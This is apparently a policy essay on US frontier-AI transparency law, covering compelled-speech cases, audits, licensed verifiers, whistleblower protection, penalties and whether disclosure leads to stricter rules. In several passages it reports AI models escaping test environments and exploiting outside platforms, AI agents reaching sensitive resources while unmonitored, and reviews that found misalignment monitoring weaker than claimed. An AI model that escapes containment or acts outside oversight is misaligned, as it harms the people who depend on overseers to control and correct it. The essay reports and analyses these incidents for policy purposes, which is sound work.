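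In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services, not the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. It added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

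Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 involve requirements closer to AI reporting. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the reports would force them to take positions on contested questions. California later gave up those provisions in a settlement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online services report on how their designs might expose children to harmful content. Those reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, so sending a risk assessment only to the government does not by itself resolve the First Amendment problem.

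The latest ruling, of 9 November 2026, concerns California's climate disclosure laws. The court split them three ways, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys.** These are facts about its operations that matter to investors. The duty to report them probably survives intermediate scrutiny, and the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.
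- **Emissions by suppliers and customers.** These concern other people's conduct, so the court applied strict scrutiny and found that the duty probably fails.
- **Reports on climate-related financial risk.** The court held that this duty compels subjective judgements and also probably fails.

The challengers had argued that both laws make businesses either "parrot the State's views on climate change," in the words of a supporter, the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), or explain why they disagree. The court rejected this argument for a company's own emissions, since reporting a quantity of gas does not require accepting blame. It was more receptive to the argument about financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation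 and lawsuits, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. It also thought the state could encourage voluntary disclosure instead. The panel was divided, and the ruling decides only who is likely to win, so a later court could change the result.

The same court is considering xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data under 12 headings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports xAI's arguments that the law compels speech, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. The company says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI has not identified a specific secret the law would expose. The state's attorney general calls the summaries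 "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which normally defends speakers against the government, supports the state. Its case page, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), says that transparency laws can break up companies' "information monopolies".

A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026, applying intermediate scrutiny. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not ruled as of 28 November, and the law remains in force.

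These cases suggest how a challenge to federal AI reporting might go:

| Reporting item | Government's argument | Company's argument | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test counts, results, dates and facts of incidents | Facts about the company's own product and conduct | Publication implies that the product is dangerous | Safest |
| The safety framework | The company describes rules it wrote itself | The law dictates the topics and presumes that the risk is real | Fairly safe |
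| Reasons for a release or a changed rule | The company only reports why it acted | The state makes it defend itself in public | Uncertain |
| A forecast of catastrophic risk | The subject is safety, not politics | The forecast is a contested opinion about the future | Exposed |
| What customers or criminals may do with the model | Misuse is the main danger | This concerns other people's conduct | Most exposed |

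The fourth row is a problem for the FRONTIER Act, which requires summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries resemble the climate-risk reports that the court rejected. A company could argue that the subject is politically contested, since the president calls the alarm about AI a hoax. But the government would have a stronger case than California had. Preventing a mass killing is a compelling interest, and while a state can estimate emissions from industry averages, officials cannot estimate an unreleased model's abilities that way. The late and missing model reports of 2025 are also evidence that voluntary disclosure is not an adequate substitute.

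The law would reduce the risk further if it required Corvid to report facts about its own conduct rather than its opinion of how likely Tern 2 is to cause a catastrophe. Those facts would include the trial's numbers, its threshold and the safeguards on the released model. On misuse, Corvid can likewise report how many accounts it closed for seeking help with weapons without predicting what criminals will do next.

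The climate case also shows the danger of making reporting duties depend on one another. The lower court must now decide whether the emissions law can survive without its rules on suppliers and customers. If it cannot, the court may strike down the valid parts too. A clause in the federal law stating that each reporting duty stands alone would make the requirements to report incidents and test results much more likely to survive if a court strikes down the requirement to report risk forecasts.

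## Checking that the reports are true

A report can be false even if it survives a court challenge and reaches the right official. If Corvid Labs, the invented company, writes that an automatic monitor checks 94% of its AI agents' actions, the Under Secretary cannot tell from the text whether the true figure is 94% or 60%. An auditor with access to the logs could find out, and an engineer who maintains the monitor already knows. Lawmakers can use four checks against false or missing reports: audits, verification by outside experts, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties.

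### Audits and expert verification

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. An auditor checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate.

Suppose Corvid releases a model that crosses its 20% threshold for taking over a defended network, without the extra safeguards it promised. Halden Software, the other invented company, releases a similar model but had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. An auditor could fault Corvid but would struggle to fault Halden. An IVO could find Halden's framework inadequate because it has no threshold, and Corvid's 20% threshold too high.

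The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets these rules:

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Question | Has the company substantially complied with its framework? | Do its precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Reviewer | A competent third party, with no licence | A licensed organization that has shown its independence from the AI industry |
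| Conflicts of interest | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; pay cannot depend on the result | Under Secretary writes the rules, including on disclosure of funding |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Same |
| Duty to warn of imminent danger | None | Refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours |

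Auditors and IVOs both get access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. A company may forbid an auditor from taking notes or removing papers. Its restrictions on an IVO must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO has to describe any material limit on its access. The bill should require auditors to describe such limits too. As written, an auditor has to describe the information it reviewed but not what the company refused to show it.

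An IVO sends each assessment to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. If Corvid receives an assessment on 1 March, it has until 15 March to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those plans are adequate. By 31 March, Corvid must send the Under Secretary a report that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment. If the IVO later concludes that a favourable finding no longer holds, it must report that within seven days.

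The 72-hour rule applies when an IVO determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary can then consider an emergency order. But the 72 hours start only when the IVO makes that determination, and the bill sets no limit on how long the IVO may take.

IVOs also have to apply a difficult standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, for an expected loss of $100 billion. Nobody has a reliable way to tell those two probabilities apart, so two honest IVOs could reach opposite verdicts. A company would also have a reason to exaggerate the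 benefits. The Under Secretary could reduce both problems by making IVOs judge specific matters, such as whether the safeguards withstand a skilled attempt to get around them.

The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If the new office is slow to license one, the largest developers will be subject only to the annual audit until then.

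### Gaps in the July text

The bill's main ban on false statements by developers covers only the model report, but other provisions cover some of what it leaves out. A developer that puts false information in its registration statement faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, and one that misleads the Under Secretary in its response to an IVO's assessment faces up to $1 million a day. IVOs may not knowingly misrepresent anything material either, but the bill sets no fine for an IVO that does, and the main punishment would be losing its licence.

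These provisions leave out safety frameworks, incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. General criminal law fills much of this gap, because knowingly and willfully lying to a federal agency about something material can bring five years in prison. That law would apply to incident reports and quarterly summaries, but prosecutors would have to prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt. It applies less clearly to a framework the company only posts on its website. A company that ignores a promise in its framework violates the duty to follow it, but a false statement of fact, such as a claim that outside testers approved its filters, could escape both that duty and the criminal law. Congress could close the gap by extending the civil ban to every document the bill requires.

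The bill does not specifically forbid the compliance auditor from lying. A lead auditor must sign the report, but has no licence that could be revoked and faces no penalty under the bill.

The rules on who sees the audit report conflict. One provision has the company send officials the redacted version, and another gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general a redacted copy even on request. Yet the general rule on redactions requires a company to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The better reading is that the Under Secretary gets the full audit, while the attorney general, who would bring a case over any violation in it, gets only the redacted version. The bill gives both officials the unredacted report on request for IVO assessments, and the sponsors could copy that rule for audits. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute,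 one of the supporters quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, also asked for clearer auditing provisions.

### What outside reviewers have found

The best evidence on whether such reviews are useful comes from METR, an evaluation group that has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low in July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

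Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

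So someone who read only the public version would have reached the right conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much. That matters because the next model may be more capable, and the company would then have to rely on the safeguards that the reviewers doubted, rather than on the model's limited ability. An IVO that reached the same view would have to list the weak monitoring as a deficiency and recommend a remedy, even though it agreed that the current risk was low.

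METR had more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, finding it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

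A reviewer can also get a company to correct its report. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

Preparing for a review can uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched its test records and found three incidents. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, its staff found a set that the July search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these records revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the other three. The company then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and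 no others as serious.

A problem with biological safeguards went unnoticed for longer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen requests. The company had not noticed the gap when it made its earlier assessment, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". An auditor without expertise in virology could catch this kind of failure by sending test requests through every route customers use to reach the model and checking that the filter responds.

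Anthropic's August report also describes AI agents that had access to sensitive resources while unmonitored. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such findings. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives that credit assuming that the company has not silently left out something worse, which only a reviewer with full access can check.

The evidence is limited because most of it comes from one reviewer and one company, and a company that invites outsiders in probably has less to hide than one that refuses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more companies, with a pilot assessment of the misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR has also tested how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found gaps. But all of these companies took part voluntarily and could have stopped, and a law would matter most for a company that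 would never have agreed to take part.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under the July bill, a developer chooses and pays both its auditor and its IVO. Accountants and credit-rating agencies have long worked this way, with some bad results.

Arthur Andersen approved Enron accounts that hid large debts. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit, but those fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. An IVO could depend much more on a single client, because so few companies meet the bill's test for very large developers. If an IVO has four clients that pay equal fees, a harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income.

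Credit ratings provide a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging the companies that issue corporate bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but the difference disappeared once it charged issuers too. Issuers were also paying for ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The crash had other causes too, including poor forecasts of house prices, so the earlier comparison is better evidence that payment affects ratings.

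Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly chose some of 473 plants for a different system. Auditors for this group were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and faced surprise checks of their readings. Later they also earned more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited polluted less. Because the researchers made all the changes together, the result doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

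Trahan's November revision would move in this direction by having the government assign evaluators to developers. Only a summary is public, so it is unclear how the government would assign them. Assignment would stop a company from choosing a lenient IVO, which is a real danger in the July bill because each IVO proposes its own tests and methods. But it would also let officials send a friendly evaluator to a favoured company or a hostile one to a critic of the government. Drawing the evaluator at random from the qualified ones would prevent this, provided there are enough of them.

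The July bill contains something like Gujarat's surprise checks. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. If the office used this power on a random selection of assessments, each IVO would know that another expert might repeat its work. The bill does not provide for the rest of the Gujarat system, which is fixed fees paid from a common fund.

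Supporters of the bill expect competition to keep IVOs honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the idea of a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill provides some accountability, since an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. But the bill also makes IVOs immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries that an IVO caused by willful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

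Some immunity is probably necessary, because no small organization could insure itself against a pandemic. But with most lawsuits ruled out, the threat of losing a licence is almost the only deterrent left, and an official may hesitate to revoke one if only two or three IVOs exist.

### Employees who know better

Employees see a company's work every day, including things auditors might not think to ask about. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them and auditors exposed 10%. In health care, where informants can receive a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%.

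Employees of AI companies have had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

SB 53 is the main American law written for this problem. It protects certain employees from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The bill has sponsors from both parties.

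| | California, SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Nobody |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Security flaws, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Critical safety incidents, through a confidential channel open to the public |
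| Outside recipients | State attorney general, federal authorities | Federal regulators, the attorney general, Congress | Under Secretary |
| Remedies | Court order and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | None |

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it protects too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The engineer who knows that Corvid's monitor checks 60% of its agents' actions, not 94%, might not be protected. If her job is to keep the servers running, she probably isn't responsible for safety risks and so doesn't qualify. A contractor who labels dangerous biology answers, or a salesperson who learns that a customer got past the filters, would be in the same position.

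"Illusion" is too strong, however, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute to the authorities. The engineer could use it if Corvid had given the state a false figure. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule, and the narrow definition does the most harm in those cases. A company that publishes the right documents can do something very dangerous without violating a transparency law.

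The FRONTIER Act would make this worse by displacing state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. California's ban on retaliation might survive, since it concerns what employees disclose and not what developers do. But the right to report violations of SB 53 would be of little use to employees if the state could no longer enforce most of that law.

Companies worry that broad protection would encourage unhappy staff to leak trade secrets or hazardous biological information. Both laws in the table limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers. A federal law could direct reports about biological risks to staff with security clearances. It seems best to cover everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, because nobody can predict who will come across the evidence.

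Congress could also reward informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays its informants 10% to 30% of a penalty if it exceeds $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill offers anything similar.

### What a penalty has to do

Suppose a very large developer with a yearly turnover of $30 billion publishes a required model report 90 days late. The maximum penalties differ enormously:

| Law | Calculation | Maximum | Turnover lost |
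|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | About 18 minutes' worth |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million × 90 days | $90 million | About 26 hours' worth |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $30 billion | $900 million | About 11 days' worth |

The California figure counts the late report as one violation because SB 53, unlike the federal bill, does not make each day a separate violation. The European figure is the maximum for serious violations, and the Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to demand $900 million for a report that was only late.

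Whether $90 million would deter a company depends on how much it gains by launching before the report is ready. If an early launch earns an extra $5 million in profit a day, 90 days are worth $450 million. The company could pay the full federal penalty and still be $360 million ahead. Investors may not mind even very large fines. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 when news broke that it would pay the Federal Trade Commission about $5 billion over privacy violations.

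The FRONTIER Act's daily rate is also the same for every company. Corvid, which took in $150 million over three years, would face a maximum penalty of almost two years' revenue for the same delay. A cap based on revenue, as in Europe, would be fairer to small companies and harder for large ones to ignore.

But anyone can see on launch day that a report is missing, and the attorney general can ask a court to order its publication. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, so a court could stop the delay long before day 90. When a report is late, a prompt lawsuit probably matters more than the size of the fine.

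A false report is harder to deter. Suppose Corvid's false figure for its monitor stood for a year. If the daily penalty applied, the maximum fine would be $365 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $36.5 million. Raising that chance to 50% would increase the expected penalty to $182.5 million, as would multiplying the fine by five. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Spending on auditors and whistleblower protection may therefore deter false reports more than a larger fine would.

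Enforcement also depends on who can sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties. The federal bill allows suits by the US attorney general and by any state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports, which helps if a federal administration has no interest in enforcement. But a federal suit over the same violations puts a state's suit on hold, so a reluctant US attorney general could delay the states by filing first and pursuing the case slowly.

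Fines fall on the company, while the person who decides to hide a bad result may expect a bonus for an early launch. After Enron, Congress required chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false report can go to prison. The FRONTIER Act requires signatures from the lead auditor and the IVO's lead partner, but not from anyone at the developer. Requiring the executive in charge of the safety framework to sign each model report and quarterly summary would cost almost nothing and would give that person a strong reason to check the evidence behind figures such as the 94%.

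## Whether modest transparency rules lead to stronger ones

Audits, whistleblower protection and fines can make a company's reports accurate, but an accurate report that a model is dangerous does not stop the company from releasing it. Many supporters of disclosure laws accept this and defend the laws as a first step, arguing that the information produced by modest rules now would justify stronger rules later. Congress can leave some hard choices for a second law if they are right, but otherwise the first law may be the only one for decades.

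### The argument for starting with disclosure

The argument has four steps:

1. Companies' reports show which risks are real and how well companies handle them.
2. Officials who work with the reports learn enough to write competent rules.
3. Once a company has to publish its safety promises and keep them, a court can enforce them.
4. Lawmakers use the evidence to write stricter rules for the risks it confirms.

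Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed disclosure as an interim measure until there were agreed safety standards, which would take months or years. The company expected the reports to help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. It also wanted the law to require disclosures so that companies could not withdraw them as models became more powerful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, adopted the principle of "trust but verify" but did not endorse any particular bill.

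In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that disclosure should come first. He says that rules written before the risks are clear can waste a lot of time without improving safety, and that the resulting backlash makes later safety laws harder to pass. He had seen something similar at Anthropic, where most of the work of complying with the company's own fixed lists of requirements could go to things that turned out not to matter.

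By June, Amodei thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of airliners, which is required before they carry passengers.

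The most detailed recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues. They argue that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, but waiting can leave society exposed. In their view, California's SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence, and is a "critical first step".

These advocates are less independent of each other than they look. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the California expert group, helped write the Carnegie report, commented on a draft of Amodei's June essay and now works at Anthropic. The argument may still be right, but their agreement supports it less than four separate endorsements would. A better test is whether rules have become stricter where disclosure came first, and whether the disclosures were the reason.

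### California from 2024 to 2026

California started with a strong bill. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, to hire outside auditors every year, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto statement, he asked for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and that request led to the expert group.

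The group's draft report went further than disclosure. CalMatters reported that its suggestions included having an independent party evaluate advanced models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, said the draft might shape his smaller bill, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called SB 53 the culmination of a yearlong rethink and a possible blueprint for Congress. But the version Newsom signed in September 2025 only requires large developers to report what role, if any, outside evaluators played.

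| Date | Change | Likely main cause | Role of legally required disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | The veto of SB 1047 and the expert group | None, since no state required it yet |
| First half of 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315, with yearly audits | Other states' laws, which it largely copied | Indirect: companies were already complying in California |
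| August 2026 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | The break-in at Hugging Face | Little: SB 53 reportedly did not cover the incident |
| By November 2026 | California enacts SB 813 on outside verifiers and AB 1405 on auditors | Bills introduced in early 2025 | Probably small |
| 18 November 2026 | State government recommends mandatory safety standards | Escapes of models from tests, and AI that builds better AI | Unclear |

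The recommendations of 18 November go much further. They would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It is a political document that also attacks President Trump, so its stated reasons may not be the only ones. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor and the legislature will decide what becomes law.

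The rules tightened less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, but the evidence that the law's own reports caused this is much weaker.

Developers revealed where the risk was mostly through disclosures that no law had required, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the escapes. Amodei's main evidence in June was the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, his own company's model. This arguably supports the foundation argument, because it shows that disclosures influence policy. It also shows that SB 53 required developers to report the wrong incidents.

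It is harder to tell what officials have learned. When California made its recommendations, the first annual summary of its incident reports was six weeks away. The state consulted its Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, so unpublished ones may have informed the recommendations. The law has probably also helped the office attract expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

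The step about enforceable promises has the least support so far. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex had not led to a ruling when last reported. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, citing competition. But every company also has a reason to promise less when the law punishes broken promises.

By contrast, California's modest law, SB 53, probably helped to lower the standard in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul had the stricter first version of the RAISE Act amended to match SB 53. She might have weakened the act anyway, but the California law gave her a respectable alternative.

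### Powers to correct and to stop

The federal texts also became stronger during 2026. Two accounts of the June draft, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and one by the Future of Privacy Forum, do not mention a power to stop a model. The July bill devotes about 16 pages to such a power. Its text, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

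The secretary can start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. Suppose the secretary serves such an order on Corvid Labs, the invented company, on 1 March:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day for Corvid to ask for a hearing |
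| 10 April | Last day for the secretary to decide, if Corvid asked on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 11 July | A final order issued on 12 April lapses, unless the secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order needs a written finding, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. The order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Corvid could not avoid it through distillation. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

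A secretary who takes the full 30 days to decide has only five days left to issue a final order. Corvid can challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. If it earned $5 million a day from the model, it could lose $225 million in 45 days before a judge could consider whether the secretary had the facts right.

The disclosure of the summer's escapes probably did not produce this section. The printed text is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI identified itself as the source of the break-in at Hugging Face, and 16 pages of procedure take longer than a day to draft. More plausible causes are the hacking ability of the Mythos models, Amodei's proposal in June, and the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. That decision would explain an unusual clause that bars any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model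 because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except through this section's emergency power.

The bill has a gap between reporting a problem and stopping a model. An IVO, the licensed outside reviewer, can find that a very large developer's safeguards are too weak and recommend corrections. The developer must then describe the action it has taken or "intends to take". The provisions on these reports don't require it to make the corrections, and the secretary can step in only once the danger is imminent. Suppose an IVO finds that the filter on Corvid's model misses a fifth of requests for help with pathogens. The flaw is serious, but no attack is imminent, so Corvid might be able to reply that it will look at the filter next year. A power to order a specific correction within 30 days would suit such a case much better than a shutdown.

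Other proposals would control models before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Blocking a release is more intrusive than ordering a correction, but it may be the only effective power over open-weight models, because no order can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

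All of these powers depend on information. The secretary can't find that a risk is imminent without an incident report, an IVO's referral or a summary of internal use. But that doesn't mean reporting has to start years before the powers exist. The July bill includes both reporting duties and an emergency power. If it passed, officials could use the first month's reports to decide whether they needed the emergency power in the second month.

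### What happened in other industries

The Toxics Release Inventory, a federal pollution register, is the best precedent for the argument that modest transparency rules lay a foundation for stronger ones. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next summer a leak at the company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the inventory, which required factories to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they released each year but set no limits on releases.

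An accident had led to the reporting duty, and the first figures, for 1987, showed about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic emissions into the air. Members of Congress cited the number in debates, and in 1990 they ordered controls on 189 hazardous air pollutants. In the 20 years before that, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set standards for only seven. The reports clearly helped, but so did the 1988 election and a change in Senate leadership. President George H. W. Bush had promised a new clean air law in his campaign, and in January 1989 George Mitchell, who wanted one, replaced Robert Byrd of coal-mining West Virginia as Senate majority leader.

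The register is also famous because reported releases of the original chemicals fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and 1999. This is weak evidence of disclosure's effect, because every large factory had to report, which left no comparison group, and nobody had measured releases systematically before. The figures also came from the factories. In a 2006 study, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not show the large drops reported for lead and nitric acid.

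Better evidence comes from drinking water. From 1998, American water suppliers had to produce annual quality reports, but only the larger ones had to mail them to customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing rule cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%. The smaller suppliers make a reasonable comparison group. The study shows that disclosure can improve compliance with legal limits on contaminants, which these suppliers already had to meet, but it doesn't show that disclosure can replace such limits.

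In federal securities law, disclosure rules never developed into a requirement for government approval. In 1911, Kansas passed the first state law that let officials block the sale of shares they considered unfair or too risky, and many states did the same. Congress chose disclosure instead in 1933, and more than 90 years later a company can still sell very risky shares to the public if it describes the risks honestly. The disclosure rules did become much stricter, usually after a scandal. For example, Congress created a regulator for auditors in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

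There is fairly good evidence that investors valued these disclosure rules. In 1964 Congress extended them to large companies whose shares traded outside the stock exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that shares of the most affected companies rose 11.5% to 22.1% more than those of unaffected companies between when the extension was proposed and when it took effect. But investors read the reports to protect their own money. Most of the people a catastrophic AI failure could harm are not choosing between models, so a similar market response is unlikely.

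Cigarette labelling is a clear case of disclosure taking the place of stronger regulation. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission ordered cigarette companies to warn, on packs and in advertisements, that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year Congress replaced this with a milder label on packs only, "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and barred the states from requiring any other warning on packs. The tobacco companies later used the federal labelling laws as a defence against smokers' lawsuits, and in 1992 the Supreme Court accepted part of that defence.

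The Food and Drug Administration tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2000, partly because Congress had already passed narrower tobacco laws. Congress did not give the agency that power until 2009, 44 years after it first required warning labels on cigarettes. Nobody knows what Congress would have done without the label requirement, and the industry would have fought hard in any case. Still, the weaker laws helped defeat stronger rules in court.

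### Objections from both sides

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the broadest case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They examined requirements ranging from loan papers to medical consent forms and concluded that they rarely work. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and people must read it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. Most people don't read it, and each new form competes with the others for attention.

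This part of the critique is weaker for AI reports than for consumer forms, because a model report can work if a few dozen specialists read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political argument is harder to answer. Disclosure looks cheap and offends few people, so lawmakers can pass it, say they have dealt with the problem and move on. A senator who voted for a transparency law in 2027 may be reluctant to argue in 2028 that it wasn't enough.

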